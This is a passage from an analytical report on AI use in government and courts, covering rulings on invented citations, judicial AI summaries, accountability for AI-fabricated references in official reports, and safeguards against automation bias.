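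Cooper found that the new policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious", the standard by which US courts strike down agency action that is unreasonable or that the agency hasn't reasonably explained. The citations take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, and he had plenty of other grounds:

- HHS had told grant holders not to "normalize" teenage sexual activity without defining the word.
- It had required abstinence education across the board, despite unrebutted evidence that teaching only abstinence is generally ineffective.
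- It had itself acknowledged a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, although most of the money was for repeating proven programmes.
- It had changed its earlier policy without explaining why.

HHS might well have lost even if all seven citations had been genuine, so the case doesn't establish that invented sources are enough to make a decision unlawful. US law also requires judges to consider whether an error did any harm. One fabricated study among thirty real ones might make no difference. The error would be more serious if the fabricated study were the only evidence for a requirement, which is closer to what happened here.

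The plaintiffs didn't have to ask anyone at HHS what they had read, so the 1941 rule against probing an official's mind was no obstacle. Cooper could compare the reasons in the notices with the evidence. When the government's lawyers suggested at the hearing that the requirements were less strict than they appeared, he refused to rely on that, because a court reviews the explanation the agency gave at the time. An agency with a bad citation therefore can't simply defend its decision by having its lawyers find a better one.

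The ruling is preliminary. Cooper had to decide quickly, and without the full administrative record, whether the plaintiffs were likely to win, and he warned that his tentative conclusions might change. HHS had also offered little defence of the policy on its merits. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) stops HHS from implementing the policy until a final ruling. It doesn't restore the cancelled grants, because Cooper wasn't sure that his court, rather than the Court of Federal Claims, had the power to do so.

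Hennepin County has since challenged an $86 million contract that HHS awarded on 30 September to Guidehouse, a consulting firm. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Diverting $86M in Teen Pregnancy Prevention Funds* (2026) calls this a separate procurement dispute and notes that public records don't show whether the contract used money from the 53 cancelled grants. There seemed to be no final ruling on the policy itself by early December.

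### Judges who use AI to summarise

Judges in England and Wales have Copilot Chat, Microsoft's AI assistant, on their work devices. Official guidance treats summarising as a potentially useful task for AI but advises against using it for legal analysis. Copilot training for UK tribunals makes the same distinction and bans analysis. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Summarising a witness's evidence is permitted, but a judge who asks for a summary of the inconsistencies in that evidence is asking for something close to a finding on credibility.

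In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), Judge Christopher McNall of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, disclosed that he had used Copilot Chat to summarise the documents. He said the case suited this use because it was a case-management application that he could decide without a hearing, each side had set out its position in writing, and he didn't have to judge anyone's honesty. He treated the summaries as first drafts, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and didn't use the software for legal research. He wrote that he had weighed the arguments entirely himself.

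Few settings are as favourable as this one. The parties had written the documents and would read the tribunal's reasons, so a side whose main argument had been left out would probably notice and could appeal. Almost none of these features are present in an asylum appeal that depends on whether the judge believes the applicant. McNall's disclosure was also voluntary. Under the guidance, judges are personally responsible for what they issue in their names, but they don't generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. Other judges may therefore have used AI summaries without anyone outside the court knowing.

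In a 2024 ruling, Colombia's Constitutional Court considered whether ChatGPT had taken the place of a judge who put questions to it in a case about medical costs for an autistic child. The court found no breach of due process, because the judge had worked out his decision and the reasons for it before he consulted the chatbot. An official who decides from a summary can't easily meet that test, because a summary is meant to be read before the decision is made.

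### Questions that courts have not settled

Zerilli and colleagues looked for legal disputes about automation bias in policing, immigration, welfare and healthcare in France, Germany, the United States, India, Australia and Canada. Automation bias had not become a major concern in any of the six countries, though the researchers expected more litigation over public-sector algorithms. The best-known failure they describe is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated welfare debts by averaging people's income. The government eventually compensated many of its victims. But the legal flaw was the averaging, which would have been wrong even if officials had checked every sum.

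Britain still relies mostly on general principles. Mondaq's *AI and public law* (2025) notes that the UK had no specific legal framework for the state's use of automated decisions at the end of 2025. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has announced a review. It calls creating such a framework "the most significant current challenge in public law", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Law Commission to review public sector use of AI in automated decisions*. An earlier Law Commission discussion paper covered reliance on AI but proposed no reforms. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, has asked in a speech whether judicial review is suited to automated decisions, since it developed to hold human officials to account.

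A review of automated decisions could easily miss AI summaries, because a person still formally makes the decision. No court appears to have ruled on how much of a file an official must read when she has an AI summary of it, or on whether a summary can count as a decision under the SCHUFA test.

It is unclear whether a department has to produce the summary when someone challenges a decision. In English judicial review, public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to explain fully and accurately how they reached the decision. This duty seems to cover a summary the caseworker relied on, if the department kept it. An American agency would probably argue that the summary was part of its internal deliberations, which it can often withhold.

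Challenging the tool itself may be more promising than challenging one refusal. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the manufacturer's wish to keep its training data secret as an excuse. This part of the ruling rested on the duty of public bodies to consider equality, which also applies to a council that buys software to summarise care records. Rickman found that one model described the same needs differently for men and women, so a council that had never tested its own tool for this would need to explain why.

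## Who answers for errors when AI output enters official documents?

A court can quash a decision that rests on bad evidence without saying who was at fault for the evidence. Governments and agencies had to face that question in five cases in 2025 and 2026, after outsiders found that official documents cited nonexistent sources. One document was a White House report on children's health from the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote two others, a review of an automated welfare system for the Australian government and a health staffing plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The other two cases concerned threat reports from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and South Africa's draft national AI policy.

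| Document | What was wrong | Who found it | Who took the blame | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHA report, May 2025 | Nonexistent studies, wrong authors and journals | Reporters | Nobody in particular | Nobody |
| Deloitte for Australia, July 2025 | Up to 20 errors, including invented works and an invented quotation from a judge | A university researcher | Deloitte and one of its partners | Deloitte repaid A$97,587 |
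| Deloitte for Newfoundland and Labrador, May 2025 | At least 4 invented papers | A local news site | Deloitte, in a statement | The province, with no known refund |
| ENISA, October and November 2025 | 26 of 492 footnotes wrong in one report | Researchers at a German university | The agency as a whole | Nobody |
| South Africa's draft policy, April 2026 | At least 6 of 67 sources invented | A news site | Two suspended officials | The public, through delay |

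These five cases are a poor guide to how often official documents contain errors, because they include only errors that an outsider noticed and a newspaper reported. Invented references are also much easier to spot than omissions, so a report that left out the most important study would probably have caused no scandal.

### Outsiders found the errors

The news site NOTUS reported that seven studies cited in the MAHA report did not exist. The Washington Post then found that dozens of the footnotes contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves in links, according to George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*. In Germany, researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule became suspicious of ENISA's reports because many passages didn't seem to make sense. When they clicked on the source links, many led nowhere. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI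 for reports* cites the magazine *Der Spiegel*'s count of 26 wrong footnotes.

South Africa's Cabinet approved the draft AI policy on 25 March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Two weeks later, News24 reported that some of the articles it cited were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, admitted to Parliament that his department had learned of the fictitious citations from the press, according to iAfrica's *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*. He said there were "a maximum of six", while a civil rights group had counted at least six.

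None of these discoveries required inside information. At three minutes each, looking up South Africa's 67 references would have taken less than three and a half hours, and even ENISA's 492 footnotes would have taken about 25 hours.

Deloitte initially said that its staff had checked their Australian report. In a letter that the Department of Finance later released, the firm explained that the team had used AI tools just before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Everyone on the team had training in the responsible use of AI, including the need to compare output with the sources. Their review corrected some errors but missed others.

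Six weeks later, Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, wrote to the employment department to apologise because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both letters can be true if staff reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. But the letters suggest different remedies. If trained staff followed the process and still missed invented books, the process needs changing, but if they skipped steps, the firm needs to find out why.

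Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors in Deloitte's report because it attributed a book he had never heard of to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. Another reference gave the right author and journal for an article by Terry Carney but the wrong title. According to the complaint a journalist forwarded to DEWR, Australia's employment department, Deloitte cited the article to justify a point about software design, although the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

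Deloitte said in both cases that the errors did not affect its findings. That is plausible for Newfoundland's forecasts of how many health workers it will need, since a forecasting model may not depend on the papers in question. It is harder to accept for the claims that cited the invented papers, including some about payments to recruit and keep staff. Either those claims have lost their evidence or the papers were included only for show. Rudge took the second view of the Australian references, calling them "tokens of legitimacy".

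### Who paid

Some accounts greatly overstate the Australian refund. In an overview of the five cases, iAfrica reported that Deloitte had repaid $290,000 of the $440,000 it charged. But both figures are the full contract price, the first in US dollars and the second in Australian dollars, as shown in the Associated Press story *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, published by Castanet.

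The correct figure is A$97,587.11, about 22% of the price. DEWR demanded that sum in a letter dated 8 September 2025. A month later, the Department of Finance told a Senate hearing that Deloitte had repaid it, according to the Greens (2025), whose senator had asked the question.

Deloitte's refund was the final instalment under the contract, which depended on a report of professional quality, so the amount did not reflect the seriousness of the errors or the cost of fixing them. If that instalment had been half the contract price, the same mistakes would presumably have cost Deloitte A$220,000.

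The partner responsible for the report was leaving Deloitte by December, after the firm had signalled disciplinary action. The Department of Finance began reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Deloitte had already corrected the report after a review under its chief risk officer, but that review apparently missed some errors, since the web page for DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026.

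A year after the first scandal, Western Australia treated Deloitte more severely. The firm's report on the cost of merging three universities contained AI-invented references and large arithmetic errors. In one scenario, it gave the total of A$514 million and A$145 million as A$399 million instead of A$659 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. Nobody has shown that AI caused the arithmetic errors.

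In November 2026, Western Australia suspended Deloitte from most of its government work for three months and demanded the full A$166,000 fee back. Deloitte had not yet repaid the money when the state announced the suspension, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Deloitte's report had disclosed that the firm used generative AI to gather and summarise research, but evidently that didn't lead anyone to check the references.

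In Newfoundland and Labrador, Deloitte called itself "fully responsible" for its work but didn't answer questions about a refund on the C$1.6 million contract, according to *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report* in The Independent, the local news site that had found the invented papers. Chris Bruce, a resident, complained to the province's accounting regulator, which opened an investigation but then found it had no power to continue. The regulator could investigate only Deloitte LLP, the accounting firm, and the government's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company.

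The regulator's explanation comes from Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. Brake also obtained emails showing that government staff sent Deloitte a draft of their reply to reporters and that Deloitte asked for a small edit. The province says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the firm's review. The health minister disliked the draft and wrote her own. Even so, government staff asked Deloitte to approve their statement when the government was meant to be holding the firm to account.

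The errors left South Africans waiting longer for an AI policy. Malatsi announced the withdrawal of the draft on 26 April, and ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) reports that the formal notice followed on 12 June. *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that he has since promised a new draft by March 2027, almost a year after the first.

### The problem of many hands

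In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson thought two common solutions were inadequate. One is to blame whoever is at the top, even if that person couldn't have known about the mistake. The other is to blame the organisation as a whole, which gives no particular person a reason to be more careful.

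Thompson proposed looking at individuals instead. The first question is whether a person's action or failure to act contributed to the outcome. If it did, the second is whether she had a good excuse, such as ignorance that wasn't her fault or pressure that left her no real choice.

Somebody added the references to South Africa's draft, others were responsible for quality assurance, the department put the draft forward, and Cabinet approved it. At each later stage, people could assume that somebody earlier had looked up the sources.

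Most Cabinet members have a good excuse under Thompson's test, because nobody expects the tourism minister to check footnotes on AI. Malatsi and his director-general have a weaker excuse. They could hardly have checked every reference themselves, but they could have made sure that somebody in the department did. Yet the consequences Malatsi promised were for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance.

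The theory explains how invented sources got through much better than it explains why so few people answered for them. A document's version history often shows who inserted a reference and when, so the White House could probably have found out who added the nonexistent studies to the MAHA report. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the errors "formatting issues", and a corrected version appeared within hours. If anyone inside identified the person responsible, the public never learned of it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who chaired the commission, also headed the department whose funding notices a judge criticised in August 2026 for similar citations.

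ENISA also admitted the errors as an agency. It released a revised version of one report in January 2026, and George notes that the revision corrected some of the links.

Hiring a contractor should make it clearer who answers for errors, because one company signs the contract and is responsible for the whole report. This partly worked for DEWR, which knew which company to ask for a refund. It failed in Newfoundland because the name "Deloitte" covered more than one legal entity.

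Software adds to the confusion because people can blame it without accusing anyone. Deloitte explained in a letter to the Department of Finance that the use of AI tools "had resulted in inaccurate outputs", but a member of staff chose the tool, wrote the prompt and put the output in the report. No government seems to have asked OpenAI for compensation in any of these cases. Such a claim would have been weak, since the limitations of these tools were well known by 2025 and Deloitte's own training covered them.

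In a later paper, from 2014, Thompson suggested making specific people responsible in advance for the design of an organisation's procedures, including finding and fixing their flaws. In South Africa, that would have meant naming one official to make sure that someone checked the references. It would then have been clear whom to ask when News24 published its story.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that people would too easily find somebody to blame when an automated system fails. In 2019 she used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for such a failure despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming this person similarly protects the system and the people who designed it.

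One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. They made serious mistakes, and much of the public discussion was about those. Elish wanted to draw attention to the system that had left them badly prepared.

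A case fits only if the person nearest the failure takes most of the blame despite having had little control over the system. South Africa comes closest. Within about a week of the AI policy's withdrawal, the department suspended two officials, without naming them, while the investigation continued. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) reports that the home affairs department had just suspended two staff over invented references in a white paper on immigration. Cabinet had approved both the policy and the white paper.

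But it isn't clear that the officials lacked control. The pilots of Flight 447 did not choose their autopilot, whereas somebody in the communications department chose to use a chatbot and, according to Malatsi, didn't disclose it. Anyone who did that knew more about the risk than their superiors did. The officials would fit Elish's description better if managers had encouraged the use of AI, set an impossible deadline and provided nobody to check the result. The investigation could settle this, but no findings appeared to be public by early December 2026. The suspensions were precautionary, so they don't establish that either official did anything wrong.

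In the other four cases, no junior employee took all the blame. In Australia, a partner was blamed and the chief executive apologised. In the other three, no individual seems to have faced public consequences. In this small sample, official bodies were more likely to blame nobody in particular than to put all the blame on a junior employee.

Contractors also seem to receive lighter penalties than staff. Robert Shepherd, who teaches public policy at Carleton University, told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a Canadian government employee who submitted work based on false evidence would face a reprimand "at the very least". By comparison, Deloitte kept about 78% of its Australian fee.

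An asylum caseworker in Britain is a much better example of a potential crumple zone. She did not choose the Home Office's summarisation tool or her productivity targets, but the decision is formally hers. If she refuses someone because the summary omitted a second arrest, the department can point out that its instructions required her to read the whole transcript.

### How evidence-synthesis organisations divide the duties

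The organisations that publish systematic reviews have tried to settle these questions before anything goes wrong. In November 2025, Cochrane issued a joint statement on AI with the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Under the statement, authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI and AI's effect on the results.

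Flemyng and colleagues require review authors to declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments. The declaration should give the tool's name and version, the date, which parts of the review it affected, the evidence that it was good enough for the job, and any financial interest the authors have in it. Authors should also describe how they checked the output and, where practical, publish their prompts. They should decide on any use of AI when they write the protocol, so that readers can later compare the plan with what happened.

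Authors generally needn't report AI that only improves spelling, grammar or structure, but the Australian case shows how hard it can be to tell which uses are exempt. Deloitte described the two jobs that went wrong as "publishing related tasks", and formatting a citation sounds like tidying up. But the tools also had to complete citations, and the statement lists extracting bibliographic data among the tasks that authors must report. A hurried author could easily misclassify the job.

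A disclosure can also cover a use of AI other than the one that caused the errors. DEWR had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code. In its letter about the corrected report, Deloitte said the methodology now mentioned this use, but it did not mention any similar disclosure for the tools that produced the false citations.

The joint statement supports a wider set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis). More than 30 people from different organisations contributed to RAISE, including 9 of the statement's 13 authors. *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, by Thomas and Hair, lists the recommendations for four groups.

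| Group | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | Take ultimate responsibility for the review, report AI use, follow legal and ethical rules |
| Methodologists | Test tools openly and impartially, develop standards and share them with developers |
| Organisations that produce reviews | Write clear policies, support staff who use AI, monitor its use |
| Developers | Build and test tools openly, disclose limitations and interests, keep monitoring the tool |

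RAISE also covers publishers. Under the joint statement, each journal decides where in a paper authors must report their use of AI, and authors must follow the journal's policy and reporting standards.

This is close to Thompson's idea of assigning duties in advance. If a review misses a major trial because a screening tool performs badly on studies in Spanish, people can ask whether the developer disclosed this weakness, whether methodologists had tested the tool, whether the organisation had a policy, and whether the reviewers looked at the test results before using it. Several of them may have failed, and the reviewers' ultimate responsibility doesn't excuse the others.

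Some of these duties are much easier to enforce than others. A journal can reject a paper whose authors hide their use of AI. The four organisations can only call on a developer to publish its test results and refuse to use its product if it doesn't. Cochrane did something like this when it excluded tools without published validation studies from its platform study.

RAISE also asks reviewers to decide whether to use a tool, use it with extra precautions, or not use it. Thomas and Hair acknowledge that the field has no consensus on how well a tool must perform. A reviewer could therefore choose a tool with 93% sensitivity in good faith and later find that her critics think 95% was the minimum.

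### Work that nobody had time to check

A reviewer can object that it is unfair to hold her responsible for errors she had no time or means to check. Suppose a manager expects an AI summary to save time and gives a caseworker two hours for a 300-page file. At a minute a page, she can read 120 pages. If the summary leaves out an arrest described on page 210, she could have found it only by going over the two hours or happening to read that page.

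The objection is sound, but other people are still responsible. The manager chose the two hours, and somebody else bought the tool and could have asked for its error rate or insisted on links to the source. The duty the caseworker couldn't carry out falls on both of them. They should have to show that the time and the tool were adequate, and answer for the omission if they never tried to find out.

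In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that US rules requiring a human to review AI output may achieve little if officials have no real chance to scrutinise it. He also reports experiments in which tools that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and later to miss even obvious errors. If that holds in government offices, whoever buys the tool affects both how well reviewers can check its output and how long they have to do it.

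The caseworker still has some duties of her own. She knows she read only 120 of the 300 pages, so she shouldn't sign a statement that she considered them all. She can tell her manager that the target is too tight. She may face consequences for saying so, and the department also has to make it safe for her to speak up.

Managers can make the same objection about the people above them. The minister may have set the target, and the finance ministry may have refused money for more staff. Under Thompson's test, the responsibility of each depends on what they knew and could have changed. A manager who warned that two hours was too short and lost the argument has a better excuse than one who never asked. A minister who kept the target despite knowing how often the summaries failed the specialists' checks has hardly any excuse.

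The objection does little to excuse the institutions in the five document cases. Deloitte controlled its own staffing and could have assigned someone to spend a day checking the references. South Africa's communications department had months to prepare its draft. Individual employees may still have had too little time, so it matters whether the South African investigation looks at workloads as well as at the two officials.

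Buyers have some ways to meet their share of the responsibility. Newfoundland and Labrador now requires companies bidding for its contracts to disclose all intended uses of AI, and reserves the right to assess the risks before or after awarding a contract. If another report contains invented sources, the province will find it harder to blame only the consultant, because it will have known about the AI and had the right to investigate.

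## Which safeguards keep the decision with the people responsible for it?

Training officials or telling them to check AI summaries carefully does not reliably prevent automation bias. The more promising safeguards change how the work is done, for example by making claims quick to verify or by holding back the AI's output until the official has formed a view. Most of these safeguards use up some of the time the software saves.

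### A link from each statement to its source

Explanations can make people rely too much on an AI's answer. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they reduce that overreliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Source links make checking easy, since opening the cited page of a transcript takes much less effort than reading all of it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested source links with 46 physicians. Each physician answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians and the assistant disagreed, the physicians' judgment of the sources mattered a great deal.

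| | At least one source seemed to support the assistant | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Assistant wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the supportive sources were not assigned at random. A physician already persuaded by the wrong answer may have read its source generously. Even so, 15 physicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one despite having the sources on screen.

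Checking links also takes time. At a minute each, checking 12 statements would use up about half of the 23 minutes that the Home Office's tool saved per case. Links also can't show what a summary left out. To help reveal omissions, an office could shade every passage of the file that no statement cites. In Mrs Hale's note, the shading would have drawn attention to the falls in one version and the tablets in the other. Nearly all of a 300-page file would be shaded, so this method would suit short documents best.

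### Checking that cited works exist

Software can look up each reference in an index such as PubMed and flag those with no match. Suppose five of a report's 500 references are invented, and the software flags those five along with 10% of the real ones, mostly government reports and old books that the index doesn't cover. Somebody then has to look up about 55 references instead of 500, and can do so in less than three hours.

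Checking that each cited paper exists is probably the easiest safeguard, but a real paper passes even if it contradicts the sentence citing it. The immigration and asylum chamber of the UK's Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in fictitious cases in late 2025. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a lawyer who applies for judicial review there must now sign a statement of truth that every authority cited exists, that the citation given leads to it, and that it supports the legal point. Anyone who signs when the authorities are false should expect the tribunal to refer them to their regulator.

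A signature alone guarantees little. In one of the two cases behind the ruling, a trainee drafted an application citing several authorities that the judge couldn't find. The trainee hadn't verified the references, and the supervisor signed the form's existing statement of truth anyway. The new wording is more specific, so a signatory can't easily claim not to have thought about the citations. The tribunal also said that it didn't matter how the errors had arisen, and that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who misses her own.

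A ministry could ask its consultants and its own staff to sign the same certificate. They would need time to read the cited passages, but a careful author should have read them already. It covers only what the document cites, so a lawyer or a consultant could sign it truthfully after leaving out the most important study.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

An official can read the source and write down a provisional view before the software shows her anything. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing because they make people think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forms that most reduced over-reliance were often frustrating or cumbersome to the people using them.

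In the most relevant experiment on summaries, *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people judged four Amazon products using the product description, an AI summary of customer reviews, and four actual reviews. Some people always saw the summary before the reviews, and others always saw it after. The researchers had rewritten the summaries to be favourable or unfavourable. A summary that came first shifted people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 when it came after the reviews. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. Participants said the reviews helped them more, and often underestimated the summary's effect on their opinion. The stakes were low and four reviews are easy to read in full, but an office faces the same choice of whether to show people the summary or the sources first.

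Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which nearly 800 people, from the general public to primary care physicians, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Those who saw the tool's recommendation first deferred to it more, and this effect was particularly strong among physicians when the recommendation came with a written explanation.

Two other trials make the human-first order look less useful. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports the first, in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms and the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw it before giving their own, and abandoned a correct reading for it in 61 of 180 (34%) when they saw it afterwards. With so few readers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit,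 but writing down an answer first clearly didn't make them immune to the AI's errors. Heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI cut both rates to about 17–18%. That supports the idea behind source links, although the radiologists apparently used the heatmaps in their last session, when they had had more practice.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting AI before and after answering, using 70 American clinicians and a customised GPT-4. Clinicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, but the difference was not significant. Without AI, clinicians scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

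Nobody had planted errors in that trial, and the AI on its own scored at least as high as either group, so following it usually helped. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of veterinary radiologists, those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The human-first order therefore protects an office from some bad advice but also makes it lose some good advice, and that loss grows as the software improves. The order would make little sense for extracting publication years, but much more for decisions to refuse asylum.

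In the same trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently, but in 48% of a sample its diagnoses included all three of the clinician's, compared with 3% when it hadn't been given them. This flaw is easy to fix, and an office that wants a second opinion should withhold the official's view from the model until the model has produced its own.

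Forming an independent view first added only about a minute per case in that trial, but the cases were short. For a 300-page file, it means reading all 300 pages, which may take as much time as the tool was supposed to save.

### AI as the second reviewer

If the official has to read everything anyway, the software can check for anything she missed. In screening, she and the software work in parallel, and someone settles the disagreements.

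At the rates from the otto-SR study, a person screening 10,000 records with 200 eligible studies would miss 37 of those studies. If her mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the software would keep about 35 of the 37. The two would disagree on roughly 425 records, and settling them at two minutes each would take 14 hours. That is worthwhile even if shared mistakes reduce the 35 somewhat, and the team still saves the time of a second human screener.

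With a case file, the caseworker could read the transcript and draft her decision before the software lists facts in the transcript that her draft doesn't mention. A false entry in that list would do little harm, because she could look it up and dismiss it. A missing entry would do less harm than in a summary, because she would already have read the transcript. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that radiologists coped well with false alarms from AI but may search less thoroughly when it flags nothing, which is a good reason to finish the search before looking at the AI's results.

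The likely failure is a list with 60 trivial omissions for every important one. Doctors already get drug alerts that are mostly trivial, and they override 55% to 98% of them, depending on the study, according to *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, a blog post by the consultancy Nordic.

### Warnings about doubtful output

Software can also flag answers that may be wrong. The best test of this is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 trial in which warnings raised diagnostic scores. Seventy-two physicians in Pakistan, all trained in AI, worked through six written cases. They could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

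Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic light for each case. Qazi and colleagues set the light by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rate their confidence in the recommendation, then averaging the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green if all three models were fully confident. Blinded reviewers scored the answers much as in the team's 2025 trial.

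The group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The bias shrank, but there is no evidence from the trial that it disappeared. Both groups received the same flawed advice, so the trial did not measure how the physicians would have done without the errors. In the 2025 trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points. If the errors had about the same effect this time, the warnings prevented roughly half of the loss, though the confidence interval runs from a tenth to nearly all of it.

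The result may also overstate how well the traffic light works. People inserted the errors into the recommendations, and other models may spot such errors fairly easily. GPT-5.1 may give full confidence ratings to its own mistakes, and the other two models could miss them too. The light would then be green for a wrong recommendation, and the physician would get no warning.

Such effects also tend to weaken in ordinary use. In *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026), prompts in doctors' software improved adherence to a diabetes guideline by about 5 points in a pilot but had no effect in the full trial. Nordic cites an analysis of 126 trials run by two American government "nudge units", which found an average effect of 1.4 points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. Those trials weren't about AI, but an office would probably see less than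 the full 7.6 points.

A warning can also create its own bias. In *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, teachers gave identical text lower marks when it came with a report that AI had probably written it. Red highlighting on ordinary phrases reduced the marks for language even when the reported share of AI content was low. If software marked an asylum applicant's account of an arrest in red because the summary of it might be unreliable, a tired caseworker could doubt the applicant instead of the summary.

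### Planted errors that test the reviewers

To find out how many errors its reviewers catch, an office can plant some in the summaries they check. Airports have long done this with software that inserts the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

Planting errors may also make reviewers more vigilant, because good software makes few errors and people find it hard to keep looking for things they almost never see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures of cluttered bags missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

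If an office plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 70, the true detection rate is probably between 60% and 78%. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, which are easy to make by deleting a sentence from a correct summary. The main danger is that a planted error reaches a real decision. Using copies of closed cases avoids this, but staff may recognise the copies as tests and read them more carefully than usual. The planted errors also have to resemble those the software makes, because a reviewer who catches every wrong date of birth may still miss every case where the summary leaves out a "probably" that was in the source.

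### How many outputs to check

To find out how often the summaries themselves are wrong, an office needs a random sample and somebody who checks each item against the source. The number of checks is

n = z² p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected error rate, d is the margin of error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, n = 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004, or about 865. Because d is squared, halving the margin quadruples the work. A margin of 5 points needs only 139 checks. (The 203 summaries that the Home Office sampled gave a margin of about 6 points, because the error rate was higher.) An office that has produced only 1,000 summaries in all can manage with 464 checks for the 2-point margin, since the sample then covers much of the total.

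Checking for omissions takes the most time. If each check means reading 300 pages at a minute a page, 865 checks take more than 4,300 hours, or over two years' work for one person. Most offices would do better to read 139 files properly than to skim 865.

Managers tend to overestimate what a sample with no detected errors proves. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if 300 checks find no errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, or 700 bad summaries in 70,000. This assumes the checkers catch every error. If they catch only 70%, the rate could be about 1.4%.

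The sample has to be random, and the office should draw a new one after each change of model or prompt.

### A record of what the official read

An office should save the exact text that the official saw, the model's version and the prompt. Saving these is easy. Logging which pages the official opened is more intrusive, and is useful mainly for disproving a claim that she read a file. If she had a 300-page file open for only four minutes, she did not read it all. But staff who know about the log will learn to scroll through files without reading them.

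If an office records an official's provisional view before she reads the summary and her decision afterwards, it can see how often officials change their minds and in which direction. If 20 of 100 caseworkers moved from grant to refuse after reading the summary and only 2 moved the other way, managers would have a good reason to look at what the summaries emphasise. Pesapane, who led the mammogram study, and colleagues also suggest recording what readers think before they see the AI's answer, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

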